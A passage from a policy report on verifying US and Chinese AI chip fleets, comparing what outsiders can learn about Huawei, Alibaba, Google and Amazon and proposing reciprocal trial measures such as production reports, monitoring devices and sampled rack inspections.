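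Huawei's Ascend chips are easier to find by satellite than most American chips because they need more power for the same work. The Horinger site has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 790 at Amazon's site in Indiana and 1,240 at the Oracle site in Texas. If Firm A's missing 10,000 H100-equivalents were Ascends, they would need about 21 megawatts, twice the level at which satellite searches become unreliable. The same computing capacity at the Texas site's ratio would need only about 8 megawatts, which is below that level.

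The gap may also grow. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to get almost three times as much computing power from each megawatt by 2028, but it expects Horinger to get about 400 H100-equivalents per megawatt that year, slightly less than now. A government that wanted to hide a cluster in China would therefore do better to fill it with smuggled Nvidia chips.

### Alibaba and T-Head

Alibaba publishes more than Huawei, but until 2026 it published almost nothing about its chips. In their letter in Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026), the chairman and chief executive write that T-Head's AI chips have "achieved production at scale" and supply Alibaba's cloud, but they don't say how many chips there are.

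On a call with analysts on March 19, 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described the size of T-Head's business for the first time. He said that T-Head had delivered more than 470,000 chips in total and that its annualized revenue was above 10 billion yuan, about $1.5 billion (杨, 2026, *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO*).

It isn't clear which chips he meant. The total could include T-Head's server processors or storage controllers as well as its AI chips, but it is too low to include its radio tags, which normally sell by the million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts all 470,000 as AI accelerators worth 0.15 of an H100 each. That makes 70,500 H100-equivalents, less than Huawei has at Horinger alone.

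Outsiders also don't know how many of these chips Alibaba keeps. 杨 reports that external customers had a share of more than 60 percent by June 2026, but this could be a share of customers, chips or revenue. If it is a share of chips, Alibaba itself uses fewer than 188,000 of the 470,000. But many external customers may be renting chips in Alibaba's data centers, and those chips would still belong in Alibaba's declaration.

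Market rankings of Chinese GPU makers disagree. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Plans Spinoff of Chip Arm T-Head Amid AI Boom* (2026) reports that an unnamed source ranked T-Head first by 2025 shipments, while the research firm IDC ranked it second, behind Huawei. T-Head has delivered 470,000 chips in its whole history, so it could have outshipped Huawei in 2025 only if Huawei's output was far below most estimates. The unnamed source may instead not have counted Huawei's Ascend chips as GPUs.

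A stock market listing could answer some of these questions. T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on September 11, 2026, and Alibaba announced the filing on November 10, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026). The exchange has allowed Alibaba to proceed with the spin-off but has not yet approved the listing. Alibaba says it is spinning off T-Head so that investors can value the unit separately, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* (2026).

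T-Head hasn't published a prospectus yet. A company that files confidentially in Hong Kong normally publishes its prospectus only after the exchange's listing committee has held a hearing. No company passed a hearing in the week to December 6, according to Eastmoney's *港股IPO周报* (2026). Reuters reported that T-Head plans to list in 2027 and raise $2 billion to $3 billion.

Hong Kong's rules would normally require the prospectus to include about three years of audited accounts, the share of sales that goes to the five largest customers, and the share of purchases that comes from the five largest suppliers. The rules don't require a count of chips, and companies often replace the names of customers and suppliers with letters. ChinaTalk expects prospectuses from Chinese chip companies to make shipments easier to estimate.

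The most useful part of T-Head's prospectus for a verifier would be its sales to Alibaba. Alibaba will still control T-Head after the listing, so the exchange would treat these sales as connected transactions, which a company normally has to disclose to protect its other shareholders from the parent. The prospectus should therefore show roughly how much Alibaba pays for its in-house chips, a figure Google and Amazon don't publish for theirs.

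An outsider would still need to know T-Head's prices to estimate how many chips it sells from that revenue. Epoch AI calculated an average price of about 59,000 yuan for Cambricon's accelerator in 2025. At that price, T-Head's revenue of 10 billion yuan would correspond to about 170,000 chips a year. But T-Head's prices may be quite different, and some of the revenue comes from other products.

Public records show few direct ties between the state and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit. Alibaba owns all of it, so no state fund holds shares in it directly. Cao (2026), in *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet*, used Chinese company registry data to report that T-Head had raised its registered capital from 300 million yuan to 1 billion in June. The same registries could help inspectors find out who owns the factories linked to Huawei.

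China's National Intelligence Law requires every organization, including Huawei and Alibaba, to assist state intelligence work. It is reasonable to infer that either company would help hide chips if Beijing told it to, but the law isn't evidence that either has done so. Alibaba would take a bigger legal risk than Huawei, because a false statement about its fleet could also mislead its investors in New York and Hong Kong.

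### China's official computing total

The Chinese government publishes a figure for the whole country's AI computing capacity. The total was 1,590 exaflops (1.59 × 10^21 operations per second) at the end of 2025, according to a speech on the website of the National Data Administration, a government agency, cited in a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article. Press reports in April 2026 gave a total of 1,882 exaflops. If both figures measure the same thing, capacity grew by 18 percent in a few months.

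A verifier has to know how many bits the operations use to convert either figure into H100-equivalents, because an H100 is about 30 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

| If the total uses | H100 peak speed (operations per second) | 1,590 exaflops equals | 1,882 exaflops equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 6.7 × 10^13 | 24 million H100s | 28 million H100s |
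| 16-bit arithmetic | 9.9 × 10^14 | 1.6 million H100s | 1.9 million H100s |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.0 × 10^15 | 0.8 million H100s | 1.0 million H100s |

The 32-bit result can't be right, because it exceeds Epoch AI's total for the whole world at the end of 2025. Yet Chinese planners have used 32-bit figures. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that a national program to build data centers in western China aimed for 300 exaflops of 32-bit capacity in 2025. The 1,590 exaflops figure probably uses a different unit, so it doesn't show that China reached five times that target.

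The 16-bit result is closest to an independent estimate from ChinaTalk. It added up the chips that China had bought legally (460,000 H100-equivalents), smuggled in (452,000) and made itself (904,000), for a total of about 1.8 million. ChinaTalk's full estimate is 2.8 million because it also includes about a million chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, which a national total might leave out.

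The match could still be a coincidence, because ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips alone runs from 193,500 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single American smuggling case. A verifier would also have to know whether the official total includes smuggled chips, unfinished data centers and old chips no longer in use. Even an accurate national total wouldn't show how many chips belong to Huawei or Alibaba.

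The statistic could still be useful under an agreement. The government presumably compiled it from reports by data centers or provinces. Inspectors could ask for those reports and compare them with each company's declaration.

### Four companies compared

The table shows what outsiders can learn today, without an agreement.

| Evidence | Google | Amazon | Huawei | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings and company statements | Audited accounts, no TPU count | Audited accounts, one total for Trainium2 | No stock market filings, no Ascend count | Audited accounts, one total for T-Head chips |
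| Supplier accounts | Broadcom's AI revenue | Smaller design partners, less informative | SMIC's accounts, little on linked factories | T-Head's own accounts, if it lists |
| Foundry | TSMC, revenue by process only | TSMC, revenue by process only | SMIC and linked factories, analysts' estimates only | No public count |
| Memory | Three known makers | Three known makers | Source not named, large stockpiles | No public count |
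| Permits | Local records, often detailed | Local records, often detailed | Some local government notices | Probably similar notices |
| Satellite images | Good for large sites | Good for sites, but the cooling is harder to read | Good at Horinger | Show buildings, not whose chips are inside |
| Press and whistleblowers | Many reporters, some legal protection for staff | Many reporters, some legal protection for staff | Leaks and chip teardowns, high risk for staff | Leaks and press, including a newspaper Alibaba owns |
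| Official statistics | None | None | National total only | National total only |

Leaks can be detailed even in China. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyzes a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, discusses Huawei's systems and his company's computing resources. It also examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Inspectors could ask to see a cluster of that size. But leaks are hard to authenticate, and an employee who gave documents to foreign inspectors could face prosecution under China's secrecy laws.

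Huawei's fleet is the least visible of the four, mainly because outsiders can see so little of its chip production. Alibaba's fleet is closer to Amazon's in visibility, since both companies have audited accounts and each has announced one chip total. If T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, goes public, Alibaba's chip purchases could become easier to follow than Amazon's.

US fleets are less visible than Chinese ones in several respects. Google has never published a TPU count, while Cambricon publishes a count of its chips every year. Unlike China, the United States publishes no national computing total. American cloud companies also don't disclose how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked all four major providers what share of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none would say. Such remote access is the largest and most uncertain part of ChinaTalk's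 estimate.

The American fleets are also so large that a small percentage error in estimating them can hide more chips than a large one in estimating Chinese fleets. Epoch AI's range for Google's TPUs is 1.4 million H100-equivalents wide, twice the estimated computing power of all the Ascends Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, from the Commerce Department's to SemiAnalysis's, differ by at most about 480,000 H100-equivalents. Training limits are fixed amounts of computation, so on present evidence China would have more reason to worry about uncounted TPUs than the United States would about uncounted Ascends.

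## Terms both the United States and China could accept

A chip agreement would have to give China a believable count of Google's TPUs and the United States a believable count of Huawei's Ascend chips. The two governments have started to talk about AI, but they haven't begun to negotiate over either count.

### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). In May 2026 Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold official talks on AI. At a summit in Washington in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Kevin Rudd, global president of the Asia Society, said in the CCTV report that as far as he knew the channel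 was already running.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "Super Intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese government called it AI. Yet the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A chip agreement would require the two governments to settle much harder definitions than this one.

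Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen wrote that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

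As of early December, neither government has agreed to declare chips, limit training or admit inspectors. At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use the AI dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposes that the dialogue instead turn next to what developers must do before they release a system.

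### Equal rights or equal confidence

The simplest agreement would give both sides equal rights, with the same forms to fill in, the same number of visits and the same grounds for refusing a visit. New START, for example, allowed each party 18 inspections a year. The alternative is equal confidence, where each side gets enough evidence for the two to be about equally sure of each other's fleets, even if the measures differ.

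Identical rules would reveal very different amounts about the two countries. If every large developer had to file the accounts that American stock exchanges require, China would learn nothing new about Google or Amazon, which already file them, while the United States would get its first such filing from Huawei. A rule that each party must open the foundries on its territory would cover SMIC but not TSMC, which makes Google's and Amazon's chips in Taiwan. Beijing also regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so the two sides could not agree on which foundries each had to open. Requiring records from whichever foundry makes a party's chips would work better.

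Counting both countries' fleets with equal accuracy would not give the two governments equal confidence, because the fleets differ so much in size. If inspectors could count each fleet to within 1 percent, China would still be unsure about some 40,000 H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. The United States would be unsure about only 5,000 or so of the Ascends that Huawei made that year. To make the two amounts equal, inspectors would have to count Google's TPUs to within about 0.13 percent. The United States would also want more foreign inspectors inside Chinese factories, including SMIC's, because so many of Huawei's suppliers answer to the Chinese government.

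Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. This supports equal confidence as the goal. But confidence is harder to check than the number of visits, and a government that wants to leave an agreement can always say it isn't confident. Negotiators could reduce this problem by setting a numerical goal, such as a 95 percent chance of detecting 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents within 90 days, and listing the measures for each fleet in an annex.

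The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that matching commitments matter much for now. It considers it far more important for both countries to get better at building AI safely, and suggests limited exchanges about threats and good practice. Such exchanges are easier to arrange than inspections, but neither side would learn from them whether the other had a hidden cluster.

### What each side would want to protect

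Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access inspectors need to verify compliance also reveals vulnerabilities. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. Missile silos are easy to recognize and serve no other purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centers fall between these cases.

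Inspections could expose trade secrets in both countries, though of different kinds. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that accusations of AI theft are already making the talks harder. Google would worry that Chinese engineers posing as ordinary inspectors might learn how it links its chips. Huawei would worry more about its factories, where an inspector could see how many chips fail and which foreign machines and materials the company still can't replace.

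Those facts would be valuable to the American officials who write export controls, and Washington tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen summit. Even talks without inspections can look one-sided. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, according to former US officials, AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The officials meant this as a reason for Americans to support the talks, but it also gives China reason to be careful in them.

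Inspection records could also help someone plan an attack. Some strategists already describe cyberattacks and strikes on data centers as ways to stop a rival's AI project, and a map of a site's substations and cooling plant would help a planner choose targets. Both countries have reason to worry about this, probably more so the one with more to lose. Daley adds that a government must consider what better AI could later extract from stored data. A long series of harmless-looking readings might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, or how reliable a country's chips are.

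Daley proposes designing each check to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected party see what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* likewise proposes a short list of claims that outsiders may check, while companies withhold model weights, customer data and unrelated details of their sites.

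Military work is harder to separate. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from companies including Google and Amazon, and the Chinese military could use commercial data centers in the same way. Both governments would probably demand exempt halls. Inspectors could enforce a limit on the size of an exempt hall with a power meter outside it, but even a small hall matters if the training limit is low. A 10-megawatt exempt hall at Firm A, with 10,000 chips, could reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

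The two governments have different powers over companies. The United States would need to pass a law before it could make Google admit foreign inspectors. Under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government must get a warrant if an owner refuses an inspection, and a chip law would probably include something similar. Chinese negotiators could see such a requirement as an excuse for delay. China can give Huawei orders more easily, but that power makes American negotiators doubt Huawei's reports.

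It also isn't clear who would speak for China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists eight government and military bodies with a stake in AI policy and finds that none is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of leading models. It predicts that several overlapping channels will emerge over at least one or two years, rather than a single arms control treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification sooner than technical ones do.

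### The joint paper of November 2026

Five days after the Shenzhen summit, twelve researchers from the United States, China and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries could verify AI commitments. The researchers speak for neither government. They first turn broad goals into checkable claims, such as "Firm A has one million accelerators at five sites" rather than "Firm A develops AI responsibly". They then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they treat as complementary.

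In ordinary use, oversight means that people with the right to ask questions examine records, visit sites and interview staff. Proof means mathematical evidence that an outsider can check without trusting whoever supplied it. Infrastructure means the chips, cables, power supplies and buildings, and any instruments attached to them.

Oversight of an in-house fleet works well where an outside contractor is involved, such as at the packaging plant. It is weaker inside the company, where the same firm keeps the records, employs the witnesses and runs the machines.

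Cryptographic proof has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. For an in-house fleet, the best use of cryptography may be in the chip registry. Firm A could compute a hash of each of its million entries, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat until only one was left. It would give that final hash to the inspectors and keep the list. If the inspectors later asked about a serial number, Firm A would show them that entry and about 20 intermediate hashes, which would prove that the entry was on the original list, unchanged.

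The inspectors could check 300 entries this way without receiving a map of the fleet. This would protect Firm A less than a company with hundreds of small sites, because a random sample of 300 chips would almost certainly include some from all five of Firm A's sites. The method also can't show that the list is complete, since a chip that Firm A never entered has no hash.

A chip's proofs about its own work are less convincing when the company under inspection designed the chip and installed its keys. Infrastructure checks avoid this problem if the instruments are outside the company's hardware, such as a meter on a power cable or a counter at the packaging line. These checks seem the best basis for verifying an in-house fleet. People would install and guard the instruments, and cryptography would limit what each reading reveals. Shih and colleagues stress that the mechanisms vary in maturity,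 and that practical arrangements need more research and testing with governments and industry.

### How much certainty is enough

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), by the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda with James McKeon, warns against worst-case thinking. When a government can't tell what a rival has, it tends to plan for the worst, as American planners did for decades with a Soviet first strike, and such planning is costly. Verification reduces that uncertainty, so on this view a check that would catch most serious violations is worth having even if a very determined cheater might defeat it. The piece also points out that political obstacles limited nuclear verification more than technical ones did.

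The opposing case is that one hidden training run could be decisive. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence from being built too early because they think it could cause human extinction, and a single violation might be enough. A sufficiently advanced model might also give its owner an irreversible lead. Daley accepts that this is possible, and also points out that if inspectors discover a run only after the company has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

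A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses C if inspectors catch it. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection, p, is high enough:

p > G / (G + C)

If the gain from a violation equals the penalty, the chance of detection must exceed 50 percent to deter it. If the gain is 19 times the penalty, the chance must exceed 95 percent, and if it is 99 times the penalty, 99 percent. Almost no inspection system will deter a government that believes one hidden run would let it dominate the world. Panda's argument therefore works best when a violation brings a limited advantage.

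Greater certainty would require inspectors to check more racks. The table shows how many of Firm A's 15,625 racks they would have to check, based on the sampling formula.

| Required chance of detection | 10,000 chips missing (156 false racks) | 1,000 chips missing (16 false racks) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 660 |
| 95% | 298 | 2,668 |
| 99% | 455 | 3,900 |

Raising the chance of detecting a violation from 95 to 99 percent requires inspecting about 50 percent more racks. Detecting a violation a tenth as large requires inspecting about nine times as many. Negotiators would therefore do better to agree on what size of violation matters than to argue over the last few percentage points of detection probability. These figures apply only to declared racks.

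How many hidden chips an agreement can tolerate depends on how much computation a dangerous model needs. If it needs 10^27 FLOP, 10,000 hidden chips would take almost eight years to train one, and inspectors would have many chances to find them. If it needs 10^24 FLOP, the chips would take three days. The amount needed also falls as algorithms improve. If it fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years the same 10,000 chips could train in under 11 months a model that had once required 10^27 FLOP. The parties to an agreement that tolerated 10,000 hidden chips would therefore have to review that limit every year.

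Opponents of an agreement can also exploit technical doubts for political ends. During the test ban talks, some American critics pointed out that the Soviet Union could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but Daley notes that its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Critics chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest, while supporters chose those that made it look hardest. He recommends that both sides agree on which evasion methods to test, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the remaining uncertainty while keeping the methods secret.

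Researchers can plan for a capable cheater without demanding certainty. Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, and still concluded that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Such assumptions are sensible for testing instruments, but if the two governments required a treaty to rule out every imaginable evasion, they would have no inspections and therefore more uncertainty.

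Daley observes that a country with a large enough lead has no reason to join a system that would warn its rival. Better inspections can't solve that problem. American companies have far more computing capacity than Chinese ones, so some Americans may prefer to keep racing. China could accept equal limits on training more easily than a cap on new chips, because a cap would make its disadvantage permanent.

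### Four packages of reciprocal measures

Both governments could try small exchanges long before they agree on a limit. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) uses arms control data to compare how intensively treaties verify compliance, and suggests that less intrusive checks are more feasible for AI. The packages in the table therefore start with such checks and become more intrusive if the trials go well.

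| Package | What the United States learns | What China learns | Main risks | First trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual production reports | Huawei's and Alibaba's chip output | Google's and Amazon's chip output | False figures, and use of true ones to tighten export controls | Totals for one chip on each side in 2025 |
| Jointly built monitoring device | Whether Chinese halls do the declared work | The same about American halls | Hidden circuits, and readings that reveal model designs | A power meter on a university cluster |
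| One data center on each side | How many chips a Chinese site has, and whether the checks work there | The same about an American site | Leaks about site layout, and an unrepresentative site | A search for planted dummy racks |
| Foundry data held by a third party | Whether Chinese declarations match factory records | Whether American declarations match factory records | Theft of the data, and Taiwan's status | One discontinued chip on each side |

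**Mutual production reports** would not require site visits. Each government would state how many accelerators of each model its companies had made or ordered, in packages and in dies. Neither would want to go first, because the other could adjust its own figure in response. They can avoid this by exchanging hashes of their reports and revealing the reports only after both hashes have arrived. Each government would add a long random number to its report before hashing it, so that nobody could guess the contents from the hash.

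A trial could cover the totals for Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascends for 2025. Old totals are less sensitive than current ones, and each government can compare them with existing estimates. If China's total fell far below SemiAnalysis's estimate, American officials would ask why. China might have lied, or it might have left out chips with foreign dies. Either way, the two sides would learn something about each other's definitions. If Google's figure fell far outside Epoch AI's range, China could ask similar questions. The reports would prove little on their own, but Google and Huawei would have made specific claims that inspectors could later show to be false.

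The United States and Russia never agreed on a chip that both could trust, which is a warning for any jointly built monitoring device. A current clamp and a recorder are much simpler to examine than a network processor, so they should come first. Engineers from both countries could assemble 40 identical units from ordinary parts. Each side would dismantle ten chosen at random, leaving 20 for use. If one side had altered four of the 40, the other side's ten would include at least one of them about 70 percent of the time. An altered unit is a risk to the host as well as to the inspectors, because it could record much more than the agreement allows.

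If the simpler meter works, the next step could be the gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues, which records data traffic without showing it to inspectors. Scientists could test both devices on an old cluster that runs only public models, and let teams from each country try to fool the devices. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as one of the more suitable subjects for joint research between rivals. Such research still carries a risk, because a team that helps design a detector also learns how to evade it.

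A **trial at one data center on each side** has a good precedent, which Panda and Bucknall et al. both mention. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years over how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each invited the other's scientists to bring instruments to one of its own tests, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. Two years later they agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force. The missile factory inspections described in *If you can't trust then verify* were also paired, with one site in Russia and one in Utah.

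Huawei's site at Horinger and Google's in Omaha would be reasonable candidates for a trial inspection, because satellite images have already revealed much about both. The hosts could first remove any military work. Each host would then secretly replace some working racks with dummies and put the number of dummies in a sealed envelope. At a site with 3,125 racks, like one of Firm A's, inspectors would need to check about 290 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 31 dummies. If inspectors repeatedly found none, the method would be flawed. Google could take part voluntarily, so the trial might not need a new American law, but the US government would have to approve the Chinese visitors. Success at one site would not show that a host had declared the rest of its fleet honestly, since each host would naturally offer a site where it had nothing to hide.

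**A third party could hold the foundry data** if both governments accepted it. TSMC, SMIC, the packagers and the memory makers would send it their production records. It would compare these with the declarations and report only whether the totals agreed, which would keep prices, yields and customers' names confidential. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accredited outside auditors as one way to check chip exports within about a year, although China would not accept an auditor accredited only by the United States. TSMC could sign an ordinary contract with the third party, which would let both governments avoid the question of Taiwan's status.

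This package would give China more independent evidence than it would give the United States, because Beijing has more control over Huawei's suppliers than Washington has over Google's. The United States would therefore want the third party to place its own counters in Chinese factories. The holder's records would also be one of the industry's most attractive targets for spies. Two organizations could each keep half of an encryption key so that a thief would have to break into both. A first trial with one discontinued chip model on each side would limit the damage from a leak and show how often records kept in good faith conflict.

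The device tests could start first, because scientists can do them without a treaty. The production reports need only a decision by the two governments, while the other packages also need companies to open their buildings or records. Daley cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods for the nuclear test ban, and warns that AI would need much shorter cycles. He also wants the parties to agree in advance on what happens after a violation, from extra inspections to a loss of market access. But during the trials, a mismatch should carry no penalty. Otherwise both sides would choose only the easiest chips and cleanest sites, and learn little about whether the checks could catch cheating.
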